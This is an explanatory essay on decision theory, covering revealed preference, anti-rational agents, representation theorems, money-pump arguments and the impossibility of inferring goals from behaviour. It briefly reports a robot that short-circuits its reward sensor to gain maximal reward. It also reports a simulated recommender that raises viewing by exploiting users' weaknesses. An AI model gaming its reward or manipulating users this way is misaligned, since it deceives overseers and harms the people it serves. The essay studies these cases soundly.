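# Utility Functions, Rationality and Behavioural Dispositions: What Counts as an Anti-Rational Agent

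## Utility, rationality and behavioural dispositions

Decision theory is the study of how agents choose, or ought to choose, among options. An agent may be a person, an animal, a firm or a computer program. Theorists usually describe an agent by its goal, which they write as a utility function, and by how well it pursues that goal. A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes that the agent supposedly prefers. A rational agent, in the simplest textbook sense, chooses the option whose outcome has the highest number. People fall short of this through haste, ignorance and bias, so most descriptions of real agents also include an account of error. The anti-rational agent is the extreme case, an agent that reliably chooses the option whose outcome has the lowest number. Economists and philosophers disagree about whether such an agent could exist, and it is unclear how anyone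 would tell it from a competent agent with the opposite goal.

### Two chess programs

A commenter on the online post *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* isolated the difficulty with the example of an ordinary chess program. The program looks some moves ahead, scores each position it could reach, and plays the move that leads to the highest score it can secure against good replies. If it has three moves available, with scores of 0.6, 0.1 and −0.4, it plays the first. Two edits then negate every score and reverse the search, so that the program aims for the lowest score and assumes its opponent will aim for the highest. The three moves now score −0.6, −0.1 and 0.4, and the edited program still plays the first because its score is the lowest. The two versions will play the same move in every position, provided that they break ties in the same way.

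We can describe the edited program as wanting to lose, since its scores put defeat at the top, and as pursuing that aim so badly that it wins. We can also describe it as wanting to win, just like the original, with a programmer who recorded how bad each position is instead of how good. Engineers routinely write software that minimises a quantity such as error, and nobody thinks that software perverse. The second description is surely the natural one for chess programs, but it is natural because we already know what chess programs are for, which we did not learn from their moves.

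### Goals, policies and regret

A chess player's utility function might assign 1 to a win, 0 to a draw and −1 to a loss. Adding a constant to all three numbers, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, does not change the ranking of the outcomes, but multiplying them by −1 reverses it.

When an agent makes a sequence of choices, computer scientists usually work with a reward function, R, which is a utility function given step by step. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) defines R as a function that assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each pair of a state (how things stand) and an action (what the agent does there). For example, a tidying robot's reward function might give 1 for picking up a sock when there is one on the floor, and 0 for everything else.

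A policy, written π, is a rule for what an agent does in every situation, including those that never arise. A chess program's policy amounts to a list of one move for each legal position, most of which will never occur in a game. Each entry is a behavioural disposition, which is what the agent would do in a given circumstance. A person who would take an umbrella if it rained has that disposition even during a drought.

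Regret measures a policy against a goal. It is the best value obtainable under a reward function minus the value that the policy obtains:

Regret(π, R) = V*(R) − V(π, R)

Here V(π, R) is the expected total reward from following π, and V*(R) is the expected total reward from following the best policy for R. If the best route through a maze earns 10 points and the agent's route earns 7, the regret is 3.

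In the chess case, whether the program plays well or badly depends on R. Suppose that from some position the program can either force a win or let its opponent win, and let R be 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The program wins. Under R its regret is 1 − 1 = 0, so its play is flawless. Under −R the same win earns −1 when 1 was available, so its regret is 1 − (−1) = 2, the worst possible. Calling an agent incompetent therefore assumes something about what it is trying to do.

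### Behaviour, dispositions and mechanism

Talk of an agent's "behaviour" tends to conflate what the agent has been seen to do, everything it would do, and the mechanism that makes it do so. *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2008) gives an example that distinguishes the three. A man receives the files of two candidates, A and B, in alphabetical order. He ignores the contents and takes the file on top, so he chooses A. The observed behaviour is his choice of A, from which an onlooker might conclude that he thinks A is the better candidate. He would have chosen B if B's file had been on top, and this is a fact about his dispositions whether or not anyone ever reverses the pile. The mechanism is his habit of attending only to position.

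In a case like this, reversing the pile a few times reveals the habit. But no amount of observation will distinguish the two chess programs, because they share every disposition and differ only in mechanism. Armstrong and Mindermann likewise assume an observer who knows the policy and the environment perfectly, and so can predict every action and has nothing left to learn by watching. The observer still does not know the goal, and to work it out would need some knowledge of the planner, their term for whatever turns a goal into a policy.

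Inspecting the programs' code provides weaker evidence than it seems. One program has a minus sign that the other lacks, but the commenter also described hardware with the opposite sign convention, on which the edited program activates exactly the same wires as the original.

### Two readings of a utility function

Whether the chess programs differ in what they want depends on what a utility function is supposed to describe. Okasha (2015) reports in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory* that economists typically treat utilities as mere representations of an agent's preferences, while philosophers typically treat them as psychologically real.

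In the economists' version, a utility function is a summary of choices. Schwarz's *Objects of revealed preference* explains how to construct one from what an agent would choose from a range of goods. If she is disposed to take X when she could have had Y, we say that she prefers X to Y. If her dispositions meet certain formal conditions, we can number the goods so that a preferred good always has the higher number. For example, if she would take tea over coffee, coffee over juice and tea over juice, we can assign 3 to tea, 2 to coffee and 1 to juice. On this reading, her utility function is nothing more than this numbering. *Decision Theory and Rationality*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Bermúdez's book of that name, points out that this leaves no gap between what an agent chooses and what she prefers.

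One can accept this reading without denying that people have minds. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, defends it on the ground that choices have many kinds of cause, including habit, long deliberation, impulse and a sense of obligation. Researchers have also applied decision theory to rats and pigeons, whose psychology presumably differs from that of humans. A theory that makes no claims about the causes of choice can cover all of these cases, so long as the choices are consistent. Thoma also counts hypothetical choices, so her version summarises the agent's dispositions and not just past behaviour.

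On the causal reading, a utility function describes a state of the agent that causes its choices. According to the Cambridge University Press chapter *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, preferences are subjective states that combine with beliefs to cause choices, in economics as in ordinary conversation. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, give the example of Franz, who leaves his office for Starbucks because he wants coffee and believes that Starbucks has some and his office has none. They give his desire and belief the same status as electrons, which physicists have good reason to accept even though nobody observes them directly. An economist can hold this view and still insist that choices are the only admissible evidence about preferences. Dietrich and List point out that archaeologists' theories are about how people lived, even though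 their only evidence is pots and ruins.

Okasha prefers the causal reading for describing how people decide, and argues that the summary reading is indispensable for normative purposes. Rubinstein and Salant say that economists need mental preferences to make judgements about welfare. This need not conflict with Okasha's view, because advising an agent on how to choose is a different task from judging whether she is better off. Rubinstein and Salant support their claim with a game in which two players must each pick a or b. Both players like it best if both pick a, next best if both pick b, and least if they fail to match. Almost everyone would say that both picking a is the better result. But neither player ever chooses between "both a" and "both b", since neither controls what the other does, so no choice within the game reveals the preference that makes the result better.

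### Where the anti-rational agent stands

On the summary reading, the two chess programs have the same preferences, so the puzzle goes away. They make the same choices, so any function that summarises one program's choices also summarises the other's, and it ranks winning above losing. The negated scores inside the edited program are only an implementation detail. This reading also rules out the anti-rational agent. An agent cannot always pick what it likes least, because what it likes is by definition what it picks. Anyone who describes an agent this way has written its utility function with the sign reversed.

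Irrationality then needs another definition, and the usual candidate is inconsistency. Osmani's *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* describes the standard test, the weak axiom of revealed preference. A person who has chosen x when y was available must not choose y another time when x is available. Somebody who picks a from a, b and c, but picks b when only a and b are on offer, violates the axiom.

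This consistency test is a poor substitute for the ordinary idea of irrationality. An agent that always chose the option it considered worst would pass, because it would be as consistent as one that always chose the best. Sensible people can also fail the test. In an example that Osmani takes from the economist Amartya Sen, a guest leaves the last apple on the table so as not to look greedy, though he would have taken one had there been more. If the options are simply "take an apple" and "take none", his choices are inconsistent, even though his aims are the same in both cases. Treating the last apple as a different option from one apple among many makes his choices consistent, but the reason for separating the two options is his motive, and the test was meant to work without reference to motives. Sen (2012), in *Is the idea of purely internal consistency of choice bizarre?*, concludes that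 it is. A defender of the summary reading can accept all this and say that consistency was only ever a condition for using the model. That reply seems fair, but it leaves the summary reading with no account of agents who consistently act against their own aims.

The causal reading does allow for anti-rational agents. Rubinstein and Salant imagine a man whose desires are so clear to him that an "ultimate happiness measure" could record them, but whose choices are consistent with minimising that measure. The cause might be a mistake in his "operating system", a mental problem, or a rule of thumb unrelated to his desires. His choices are orderly, so they maximise a preference relation, but it is the exact reverse of his own. Rubinstein and Salant call it absurd to treat his choices as a sign of his well-being. They are right about the case as they describe it, but their description includes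 the happiness measure. An onlooker who knew only the choices could not tell this man from a contented one with unusual tastes.

Dietrich and List deny that explanations which fit the same choices must be equally true. Rival explanations attribute different inner mechanisms to the agent, suggest different answers if someone asks him for his reasons, and may predict different choices in situations that nobody has yet observed. This is a good general defence of the causal reading, but it helps less here. New situations add nothing when the agent's whole policy is already known. His answers to questions are part of that policy too, and an agent who reliably acts against his wishes might also reliably misreport them.

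Even when the mechanism has a sign to inspect, it does not obviously support the perverse description. For Dietrich and List, a state counts as a preference partly because it motivates action. The edited chess program avoids moves with high scores and plays moves with low ones, so by that standard high scores mark what it is averse to, and it wants to win after all. An agent can want one thing and be driven towards its opposite only if something besides the drive determines what it wants. For the unhappy man, that is felt happiness. A chess program has no obvious counterpart, and one reply to the commenter held that ascribing a reward function to an agent is always an interpretation, much like seeing it as an agent rather than a collection of atoms.

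### Helping, predicting and judging

The choice of description has practical consequences, most plainly for anyone who wants to help the agent. *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* gives the case of a company that sets out to remove clickbait from its feed. Clickbait is, roughly, whatever people are likely to click on but would not ultimately want to see. If clicking on something simply means preferring it, there is no clickbait, at least until users do something else that counts against their clicks, such as installing a filter. Two companies may have the same accurate model of who clicks on what, yet one may treat the clicks as lapses and take the posts down while the other treats them as wishes and supplies more. Predicting what an agent will do doesn't require knowing its goal while conditions stay the same, since the policy already specifies its behaviour. It does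 when the mechanism changes. If the fault in Rubinstein and Salant's unhappy man were repaired, his choices would reverse, whereas a man with unusual tastes has no fault to repair. Judging an agent's behaviour depends on its goal even when conditions stay the same. An essay in The New York Review of Books asks why a leader facing invasion did not mine his oil fields or the bridges over the Tigris, if he wanted to make life difficult for the invaders. The intact bridges are consistent with a blunder, but also with his never having meant to put up much of a fight.

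## When choices determine a utility function, and when any behaviour fits one

On the summary reading, an agent's utility function is whatever assignment of numbers to outcomes fits its choices. This is informative only if the choices narrow down the possible assignments. Choices can determine the numbers almost completely or not at all, depending on what counts as an outcome and what rule leads from the numbers to a choice. An observer has to settle both before looking at the choices.

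### From shopping baskets to lotteries

The economist Paul Samuelson introduced revealed preference in 1938 as a way to study consumers without assuming anything about what goes on in their heads. Suppose apples cost £1 and loaves £2, and a shopper buys four apples and three loaves for £10. She could have bought six apples and one loaf for £8, so her choice reveals that she prefers the basket she bought. The next week apples cost £2 and loaves £1, and she buys six apples and one loaf for £13, when last week's basket would have cost £11. She has now revealed the opposite preference, which violates the weak axiom of revealed preference, and no ranking can put each basket above the other.

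Choices like these can give an order but not distances. The numbers 300, 2 and 1 summarise a taste for tea over coffee over juice just as well as 3, 2 and 1 do. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern got more out of choices by considering lotteries, which give outcomes with stated probabilities. Their theorem concerns agents whose preferences meet four axioms, which Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, sets out roughly as follows:

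- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent likes at least one as much as the other.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a coin toss between X and Z to a coin toss between Y and Z, and likewise for any other odds.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y for certain, and some other gamble between them is worse.

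Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent meets all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by that outcome's probability.

The continuity axiom also gives a way to find the numbers. Suppose someone prefers a car to a bicycle and a bicycle to an umbrella. We assign the car a utility of 1 and the umbrella a utility of 0. We then offer her a choice between the bicycle for certain and a lottery that yields the car with probability p and the umbrella otherwise, and raise p until she is indifferent. If that happens at p = 0.3, the bicycle's utility equals the lottery's expected utility, which is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3. The starting values are arbitrary. If we had assigned 50 to the car and 10 to the umbrella,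 the bicycle's utility would have been 22, which is still 30 per cent of the way from the umbrella's utility to the car's. Any two utility functions that fit her choices differ only in scale and zero point, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do.

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage showed how to infer an agent's probabilities from her preferences instead of stating them in advance. If she prefers a bet that pays £100 if it rains tomorrow to one that pays £100 if a coin lands heads, we can infer that she thinks rain is more likely than heads. Savage proved that if an agent's preferences among such bets meet a somewhat longer set of axioms, she can be represented as maximising expected utility, with a unique probability function and a utility function that is unique up to scale and zero point.

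Results of this kind are called representation theorems. They supply a utility function only for agents who meet the axioms, and most people apparently don't. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, cite experiments by Kahneman and Tversky in which people consistently violated independence, and others by Lichtenstein and Slovic which suggest that people habitually violate transitivity.

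### Unique, given the rule

Even if an agent meets every axiom, her utilities are unique only if we assume that she maximises expected utility. Suppose we square the utilities of the car, bicycle and umbrella to get 1, 0.09 and 0, and describe her as maximising the expected square root of these new numbers. This description fits every choice that the old one fitted, but it puts the bicycle 9 per cent of the way up the scale instead of 30. (We can also reverse the sign of every utility and describe her as minimising the expected value.) Nobody would prefer the square-root description in practice, but it is excluded only by our decision to describe her as maximising expected utility, not by the theorem.

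Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, made the same point about beliefs. Unless we simply assume the expected-utility framework, he argued, preferences that fit a probability function also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability. Meacham and Weisberg give an example. Where the usual representation assigns a proposition the probability p, assign it instead

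f(p) = 1/(1 − p) − 2,

with infinity for certainties. Impossible propositions now get −1, an even chance gets 0 and a probability of 0.9 gets 8. These are not probabilities, since they can be negative, have no upper limit and don't add up. But an agent with these degrees of belief will choose exactly as before, provided that she weights each utility by 1 − 1/(f + 2), which turns f back into p, instead of by f itself.

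According to Zynda, the two functions are different notations for the same state of mind, and only the features they share are real features of her degrees of belief. Both functions rank rain as more likely than snow, but they differ on how much more likely, so for Zynda there is no fact about how much more likely she thinks rain is.

Meacham and Weisberg reply that this discards too much. Almost nobody needs to think before staking a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 rather than on George W. Bush being an alien, but choosing between a bet on Bush being an alien and one on Dick Cheney being an alien takes a little thought. The natural explanation is that the difference in confidence is huge in the first case and tiny in the second, but Zynda can't appeal to the size of such differences. He also can't say that one person is more confident of something than another. These are good reasons to believe in more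 than an ordering. But thinking time is itself behaviour, so the example counts against inferring beliefs from preferences alone, not against inferring them from everything an agent does.

Eriksson and Hájek (2007), in *What Are Degrees of Belief?*, argue that degrees of belief do not depend on preferences. They imagine a Zen monk who is indifferent among all things. He is confident that the mountain he sees is Everest, but he has no interest in betting on that or anything else. If such a monk is possible, degrees of belief can exist where there are no preferences to represent. We should then treat degrees of belief as a basic notion, and something in the mind may favour one representation even though rivals exist.

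Meacham and Weisberg object more generally that being representable as something is different from being it. One can represent a cash machine as a bank teller with a tireless work ethic. Their more serious example is a Sherlock Holmes who begins as a maximiser of expected utility. A blow to the head then gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences, in the sense of his dispositions to choose, unchanged. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and knows how to do it, but he keeps acting to protect her. The theorem still assigns him his old utility function, because his choices have not changed. Meacham and Weisberg grant that it may be impossible for any mind to be in such a state, but they reply that anyone who says so is relying on a theory of how desires connect to choices, which the theorem doesn't contain.

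### A utility function for a broken vacuum cleaner

So far the outcomes have been fixed in advance. If an observer may choose them freely, choices stop constraining the utility function at all. Consider a robot vacuum cleaner that circles one chair leg until its battery runs out. Write π(s) for the action that its policy prescribes in state s, and define its reward function as follows:

R(s, a) = 1 if a = π(s), and 0 otherwise.

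Over T steps the robot collects T points. No policy could collect more, because no step gives more than 1 point, so the robot's regret under R is zero. A robot that cleaned the carpet would score worse, since it would miss a point at every step where it acted differently from the first robot. The same method works for any deterministic policy, and if a robot sometimes acts at random, we only need to reward every action it might take. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, uses a utility function of this kind to argue that if we know only that an agent acts as if maximising expected utility, we know nothing about what it will do.

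This doesn't contradict von Neumann and Morgenstern. Their agent has preferences over every lottery that one could build from a fixed set of outcomes, and that is enough information to determine its utilities. The robot's reward function is defined over its own actions. To test it in their way, we would have to offer the robot a gamble between, say, turning left because it chose to and turning right because it chose to, and no such gamble exists.

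The same method can explain away human irrationality. Meacham and Weisberg point out that many people will drive across town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill, but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. If we assumed that these shoppers especially like proportionally large discounts, their behaviour would maximise expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg object that if we count every impulse, bias and habit as part of utility in this way, utility becomes merely "the residue of preference once belief is factored out". We could then no longer use it to say that anybody had made a mistake.

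### The trader who goes in circles

Bales describes a trader who starts with an apple and pays a penny to swap it for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. He has an apple again but is three pence poorer. Theorists call this a money pump, because somebody could repeat the sequence until the trader had no pennies left.

If his utility depends only on which fruit or vegetable he holds, his choices are inconsistent, because no three numbers can make the banana worth more than the apple, the carrot more than the banana, and the apple more than the carrot. But his utility may also depend on the time. He can then value a banana above an apple at time 1, a carrot above a banana at time 2, and an apple above a carrot at time 3 without contradiction. Or he may enjoy swapping, and value each swap at more than a penny. A child who pays for a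 carousel ride also ends up where she began, but we don't call her preferences incoherent, because she enjoys the ride.

A fourth offer might help us choose between these descriptions. If he enjoys swapping, we should expect him to take it. The time-varying utilities don't predict whether he will, because they stop at time 3 and we can extend them afterwards to fit whatever he does.

There should be some limit on how finely an observer may divide outcomes. John Broome argued for one in *Can a Humean be Moderate?* (1993). His example is Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering in the Alps, because mountaineering frightens him. He prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers the Alps to staying at home, because staying would be cowardly. These preferences look cyclic, but Maurice can say that staying at home when he could have gone to Rome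 is a different outcome from staying at home when he could have gone to the Alps, since only the second is cowardly. He then has four outcomes, which he can rank consistently from best to worst: home instead of Rome, Rome, the Alps, home instead of the Alps.

Maurice's defence seems reasonable, but if everyone can always defend himself this way, transitivity forbids nothing. Broome proposes counting two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that would justify preferring one to the other. Cowardice might be such a difference, but the mere fact that it is now time 2 would not be, at least for carrots. Broome was arguing against the moderate follower of Hume, who holds that reason requires our preferences to be consistent but doesn't constrain what they are about. If Broome is right, this position is unstable, because we can't apply the consistency requirement until we have decided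 which differences it is reasonable to care about.

The summary reading faces a further difficulty. Maurice's order ranks staying at home instead of going to Rome above staying at home instead of going to the Alps. Nobody can offer him a choice between these two, because if Rome and the Alps were both available, he would no longer be turning down only one of them. So the ranking that makes his choices consistent includes a preference that no choice could reveal.

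Sen reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) discusses another case alongside the guest who leaves the last apple. Someone would accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea rather than go away, but goes away if the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. Adding an option the person doesn't choose has changed their choice from tea to leaving, which violates the usual consistency conditions. The person changed their choice because the offer of cocaine told them something about the acquaintance. Sen argues that choices, unlike statements, cannot contradict one another on their own, and that we can call them inconsistent only in light of what the chooser is trying to do.

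Broome and Sen may disagree about some cases. If our trader cared about having a carrot at time 2 in particular, he might well pass Sen's test, because his choices serve his aims. Broome would ask what could justify such an aim. Either way, the observer relies on a view about what the trader wants or what is worth wanting, and the trades do not supply that view.

### Whether the threat of exploitation makes agents coherent

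Some writers on AI have hoped to avoid these problems by appealing to competition. Steve Omohundro and later Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that an agent which doesn't maximise expected utility is open to money pumps, that a sufficiently capable agent will not leave itself open to them, and that we should therefore expect capable artificial agents to be utility maximisers. If this were right, we could know something about such an agent's preferences before seeing it act.

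Thornley objects to the premise that writers usually present as a theorem. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and Savage's theorem are about axioms and representations, not exploitation. The Complete Class Theorem, a result from statistics, does concern strategies that do worse than some alternative in certain circumstances and better in none, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Deriving the axioms from exploitation requires money-pump arguments, which rely on assumptions about how an agent behaves when it faces a series of trades. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) gives one for each of the four axioms. According to Thornley, Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms presuppose completeness, so the case for all four depends on the argument for completeness.

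Thornley argues that having no preference between two things is not always the same as being indifferent, so completeness is not trivial, even though an agent who faces two options has to do something. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will take whichever pot we add a dollar to. But someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when we add a dollar to the egg. Thornley calls this second kind of case a preferential gap.

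An agent with a gap of this kind could trade her way to a loss, but her preferences don't force her to. Suppose she owns the egg and the extra dollar. She might swap them for the album, since she doesn't prefer what she has, and then swap the album for the egg alone, since she doesn't prefer the album either, leaving her a dollar worse off. She can avoid this by adopting a policy of never choosing an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. Having given up the egg and the dollar, she then declines the egg alone and keeps the album. Thornley argues that if an agent's strict preferences are transitive, and it knows which trades are coming and can reason backwards from the later ones, this policy protects it from every money pump for completeness and never makes it act against a preference. *Let's look for coherence theorems*, an online follow-up, restates the disputed claim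 more precisely, as one about strategies in games, and offers a proof that it is false in general.

Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds when the aim is only to model how an agent behaves. But he finds no such argument for continuity. The closest one involves an agent that will pay a penny to avoid a 10 per cent chance of some disaster, and the same amount to avoid a 1 per cent chance, a 0.01 per cent chance, or any smaller one. That may be unwise, but the agent does not face a guaranteed loss, because it gets rid of a risk in return for the penny.

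Bales also doubts that capable agents will always protect themselves. A company's board may prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X by majority vote, even if every member's own preferences are transitive, yet companies in fiercely competitive markets still decide by majority vote. Being open to a money pump does no harm unless somebody knows about it and has the means to operate it. Satisfying the axioms also doesn't protect an agent against lies or threats. Computing expected utilities over a detailed set of possibilities is intractable, and effort spent on making an agent consistent could have gone into making it better informed. He concludes that the pressure towards consistency is real but limited. It may push an artificial agent towards behaving like a utility maximiser in situations that it meets often, and above all where exploitation is a serious risk.

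This more modest conclusion is plausible, but it still depends on how we describe outcomes. A money pump harms the trader only if he loses something he cares about. If he likes swapping, he has spent three pence on something he enjoys, so there is no exploitation for competition to weed out. Thornley is right that no utility function represents the collector's preferences if the only outcomes are the egg, the album and the dollar. But the collector can look like a utility maximiser too if we count "the egg alone, after turning down the egg and a dollar" as a separate outcome. So we can use an argument from exploitation to work out how an agent will pursue its goals only after we have decided, at least roughly, what sort of things its goals concern. Bales accepts this. He thinks we would need to constrain the utility function first, perhaps by studying how engineers train AI systems, and he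 suggests that the knowledge needed to do so might be more informative than the expected-utility model.

### Where the description of the options comes from

The freedom to choose what counts as an outcome strengthens Dietrich and List's case for treating preferences as mental states. If a utility function only summarises behaviour, one that rewards the vacuum cleaner for circling the chair leg is as good as any other, since it fits the behaviour exactly. Dietrich and List can ask whether anything in the machine corresponds to that reward, and whether our trader actually likes swapping. On their view these are questions of fact, even if they are hard to answer, and the answers can bear on what the trader would do if someone offered him a different kind of trade.

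Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, defends the summary reading against the complaint that a pattern of choices cannot explain the choices that make it up. Vredenburgh replies that the critics assume the wrong view of explanation. Economists can explain choices by unification, which broadly means bringing many different choices under a few general patterns, without identifying causes. This seems a fair account of what a demand curve does. It is less help with the vacuum cleaner, because a reward function copied from a policy is as long as the list of actions it was meant to explain, and so unifies nothing.

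A more serious objection is that we can't infer preferences from choices without assuming something about beliefs. In a well-known example from the philosopher Daniel Hausman, Romeo kills himself because he thinks Juliet is dead. She is alive, so he has in fact passed up a life with her, but his choice doesn't show that he preferred death to that life, because he didn't know it was available. In *In defence of revealed preference theory*, Thoma (2020) accepts that economists must therefore refer to an agent's mind to say which options she is choosing between, but denies that anything more follows. On her view, once we have described Romeo's options as he saw them, his preference can still be just his disposition to choose among them.

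Thoma is right to concede this, because the summary reading was most open to objection in how it described the options. If a robot's mechanism doesn't register the time, we shouldn't give it utilities that vary with the time. But describing options as the agent distinguishes them sets a different limit from Broome's. Maurice sees staying at home as cowardly in one case and not in the other, so on Thoma's approach his preferences are presumably consistent whether or not anyone else thinks the difference matters. And if our trader sees a carrot at time 2 as a special sort of carrot, he is consistent too, even though he has chosen trades that leave him three pence poorer.

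## Splitting behaviour into a goal and a way of pursuing it

Even after we settle what counts as an outcome, we need a rule for choosing based on the outcomes' values. Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed that the agent maximises. Armstrong and Mindermann drop this assumption because people make mistakes, and ask what an observer could then learn about an agent's goal from its behaviour.

### Planners and decompositions

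The rule is their planner, which we can now write as a function p that takes a reward function and returns a policy. What the agent wants goes into R, and all its intelligence, haste and bias goes into p. A fully rational planner returns a policy with zero regret for every reward function. A short-sighted planner returns a policy that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, regardless of what follows. The planner and the reward function together yield the behaviour:

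p(R) = π

If a pair (p, R) satisfies this equation, it is compatible with the policy π, and we call it a decomposition of π. The observer knows π and wants to find R, but p is unknown too. One equation with two unknowns usually has many solutions. Armstrong and Mindermann's Theorem 1 establishes just how many there are in this case:

For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

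To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function R, so that p(R) = π. So no behaviour rules out any goal. For example, a woman who has nursed the sick for forty years may have wanted all along to make people ill, but had a planner that turned this goal into nursing.

The planner in the proof ignores its input, but the proof would also work with a planner that returns an optimal policy for every reward function except R, and returns π for R. An agent with this planner would be perfectly competent at any goal except its own. We can't refute this description by watching the agent, because it only pursues the goal it has.

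The second part of the theorem is that, for any planner and any policy it can produce, some reward function makes the planner produce that policy. This is true by definition, but in practice it means that if we assume a planner that could have produced the behaviour, we will always get a reward function, whether or not the assumption was correct.

### One snack, three descriptions

Suppose Ruth takes a snack whenever someone offers her one. Eating it is worth +1 to her today, but it gives her a stomach ache that is worth −3 tomorrow. Skipping it is worth 0. Eating therefore earns her 1 − 3 = −2 when 0 was available, so her regret is 2. A short-sighted planner explains why she eats anyway, since it compares only today's rewards, and 1 is more than 0. (To fit Armstrong and Mindermann's range of −1 to 1, we would divide these numbers by 3, and her regret would be 2/3.)

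We could also describe Ruth as fully rational, with a reward of 1 for eating a snack and 0 for everything else, including stomach aches. Eating is then her best action, so her regret is 0. Or we could say that her planner always returns "eat the snack", whatever the rewards, and her reward function is 0 everywhere. Her regret is again 0, because no other action would be better.

The three descriptions predict the same behaviour but give a helper different reasons to act. If Ruth is short-sighted, the helper should hide the snacks, which leaves her 2 better off each time. If she is a rational snack lover, hiding them leaves her 1 worse off each time, and he should buy more. If nothing has any value for her, he can't help her. He also can't choose between the descriptions by picking the one with the least regret, because he would then never conclude that anyone had a bad habit.

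Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, put numbers on a similar case by simulating a system that recommends one video a day from a choice of 1,000. Each video has five features that bear on what a user enjoys, such as storyline, and five that exploit the user's weaknesses, such as cliff-hangers. The probability that the user watches to the end is

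exp(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²),

where Δ_R measures how far the video is from the user's preferences and Δ_p how far it is from their weaknesses. A system that knew both, and picked whatever the user was most likely to finish, got them to the end about 77 per cent of the time. A system that picked what the user would most enjoy managed only about 46 per cent. But the users' average reward was about −2.4 with the system that maximised viewing and about +3 with the one that maximised enjoyment, where 0 is the value of doing something else instead.

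Gorman and Armstrong intended this as a warning about systems that learn people's weaknesses. It also illustrates Theorem 1, because the two distances play exactly the same part in the formula for watching. Someone with only the viewing records could treat the taste for cliff-hangers as the preference and the interest in storyline as the weakness, and fit the records equally well. Gorman and Armstrong had to distinguish the two themselves, by writing a separate formula for the user's reward that counts enjoyment but not cliff-hangers.

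### Why watching for longer does not help

Computer scientists call the inference of rewards from behaviour inverse reinforcement learning. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who introduced it in 2000, already knew that the answer is ambiguous even if the agent is perfectly rational. They proved that a policy is optimal for a reward function if and only if there is no state in which the agent could gain by doing something else once and then going back to the policy. Many reward functions usually meet this condition for a given policy, and one that is 0 everywhere always does.

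Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divided this ambiguity into two kinds. The representational kind arises mostly because the scale and zero point of a reward function are arbitrary, as they are for any other utility function. Amin and Singh also put constant reward functions in this category, since they are compatible with any behaviour in any environment.

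The experimental kind arises when we have seen the agent in too few environments. A fully rational Ruth who skips the snack might get +1 from eating it and −3 from the ache. Or she might dislike the taste, so that eating it is worth −2, and not mind the ache. Both reward functions explain her choice, since both give eating a total of −2. But if we gave her a pill that prevented the ache, she would eat the snack in the first case and still refuse it in the second. Amin and Singh proved that an experimenter who can design the environments freely needs only a small number of such experiments to find the agent's reward function, apart from its units, unless it is constant.

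Their proof assumes that the agent behaves optimally in every environment. Armstrong and Mindermann add a third kind of ambiguity, which arises when we don't know how rational the agent is. Suppose we make the ache come immediately for the Ruth who eats the snack. If she is short-sighted, she will now refuse, because eating is immediately worth 1 − 3 = −2. If she loves snacks and doesn't mind aches, she will still eat. So this experiment can distinguish the two descriptions. But if she refuses, we still can't conclude that she minds the ache. Her planner may return "eat if the ache comes tomorrow, refuse if it comes at once" for every reward function, including one that is 0 everywhere.

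This is true however many experiments we run, because we can write down what Ruth does in all the environments as one policy, and Theorem 1 applies to that policy too. Each experiment eliminates some pairs of planner and reward function, but at least one pair remains for every reward function.

### What a helper can guarantee

A helper who can't find out what Ruth wants might look for a policy that does tolerably well whatever she wants. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, proved a limit on how well any such policy can do. They were studying machines whose reward signal may be faulty. For example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor, so that it registers the highest possible reward. If any fault is possible, the robot can't tell whether its reward for showering is false or its reward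 for baking cakes is. Armstrong and Mindermann carry the result over to an observer of human behaviour, who sees what people want only through planners that may distort it in any way. For any policy π that the helper follows,

max over R of Regret(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Regret(π′, R).

The left side is the regret of the helper's policy under the reward function that is worst for that policy. The right side is half the regret of the worst policy the helper could have chosen, under the reward function that is worst for that policy.

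The proof pairs each reward function R with its negative. Let M and m be the highest and lowest totals any policy could earn under R, and let V be what the helper's policy earns. The helper's regret under R is M − V. Under −R, the helper's policy earns −V and the best policy earns −m, so the regret is V − m. The two regrets add up to M − m whatever V is, so one of them must be at least half of M − m. Since M − m is also the largest regret any policy can have under R, choosing the R for which M − m is largest gives the bound.

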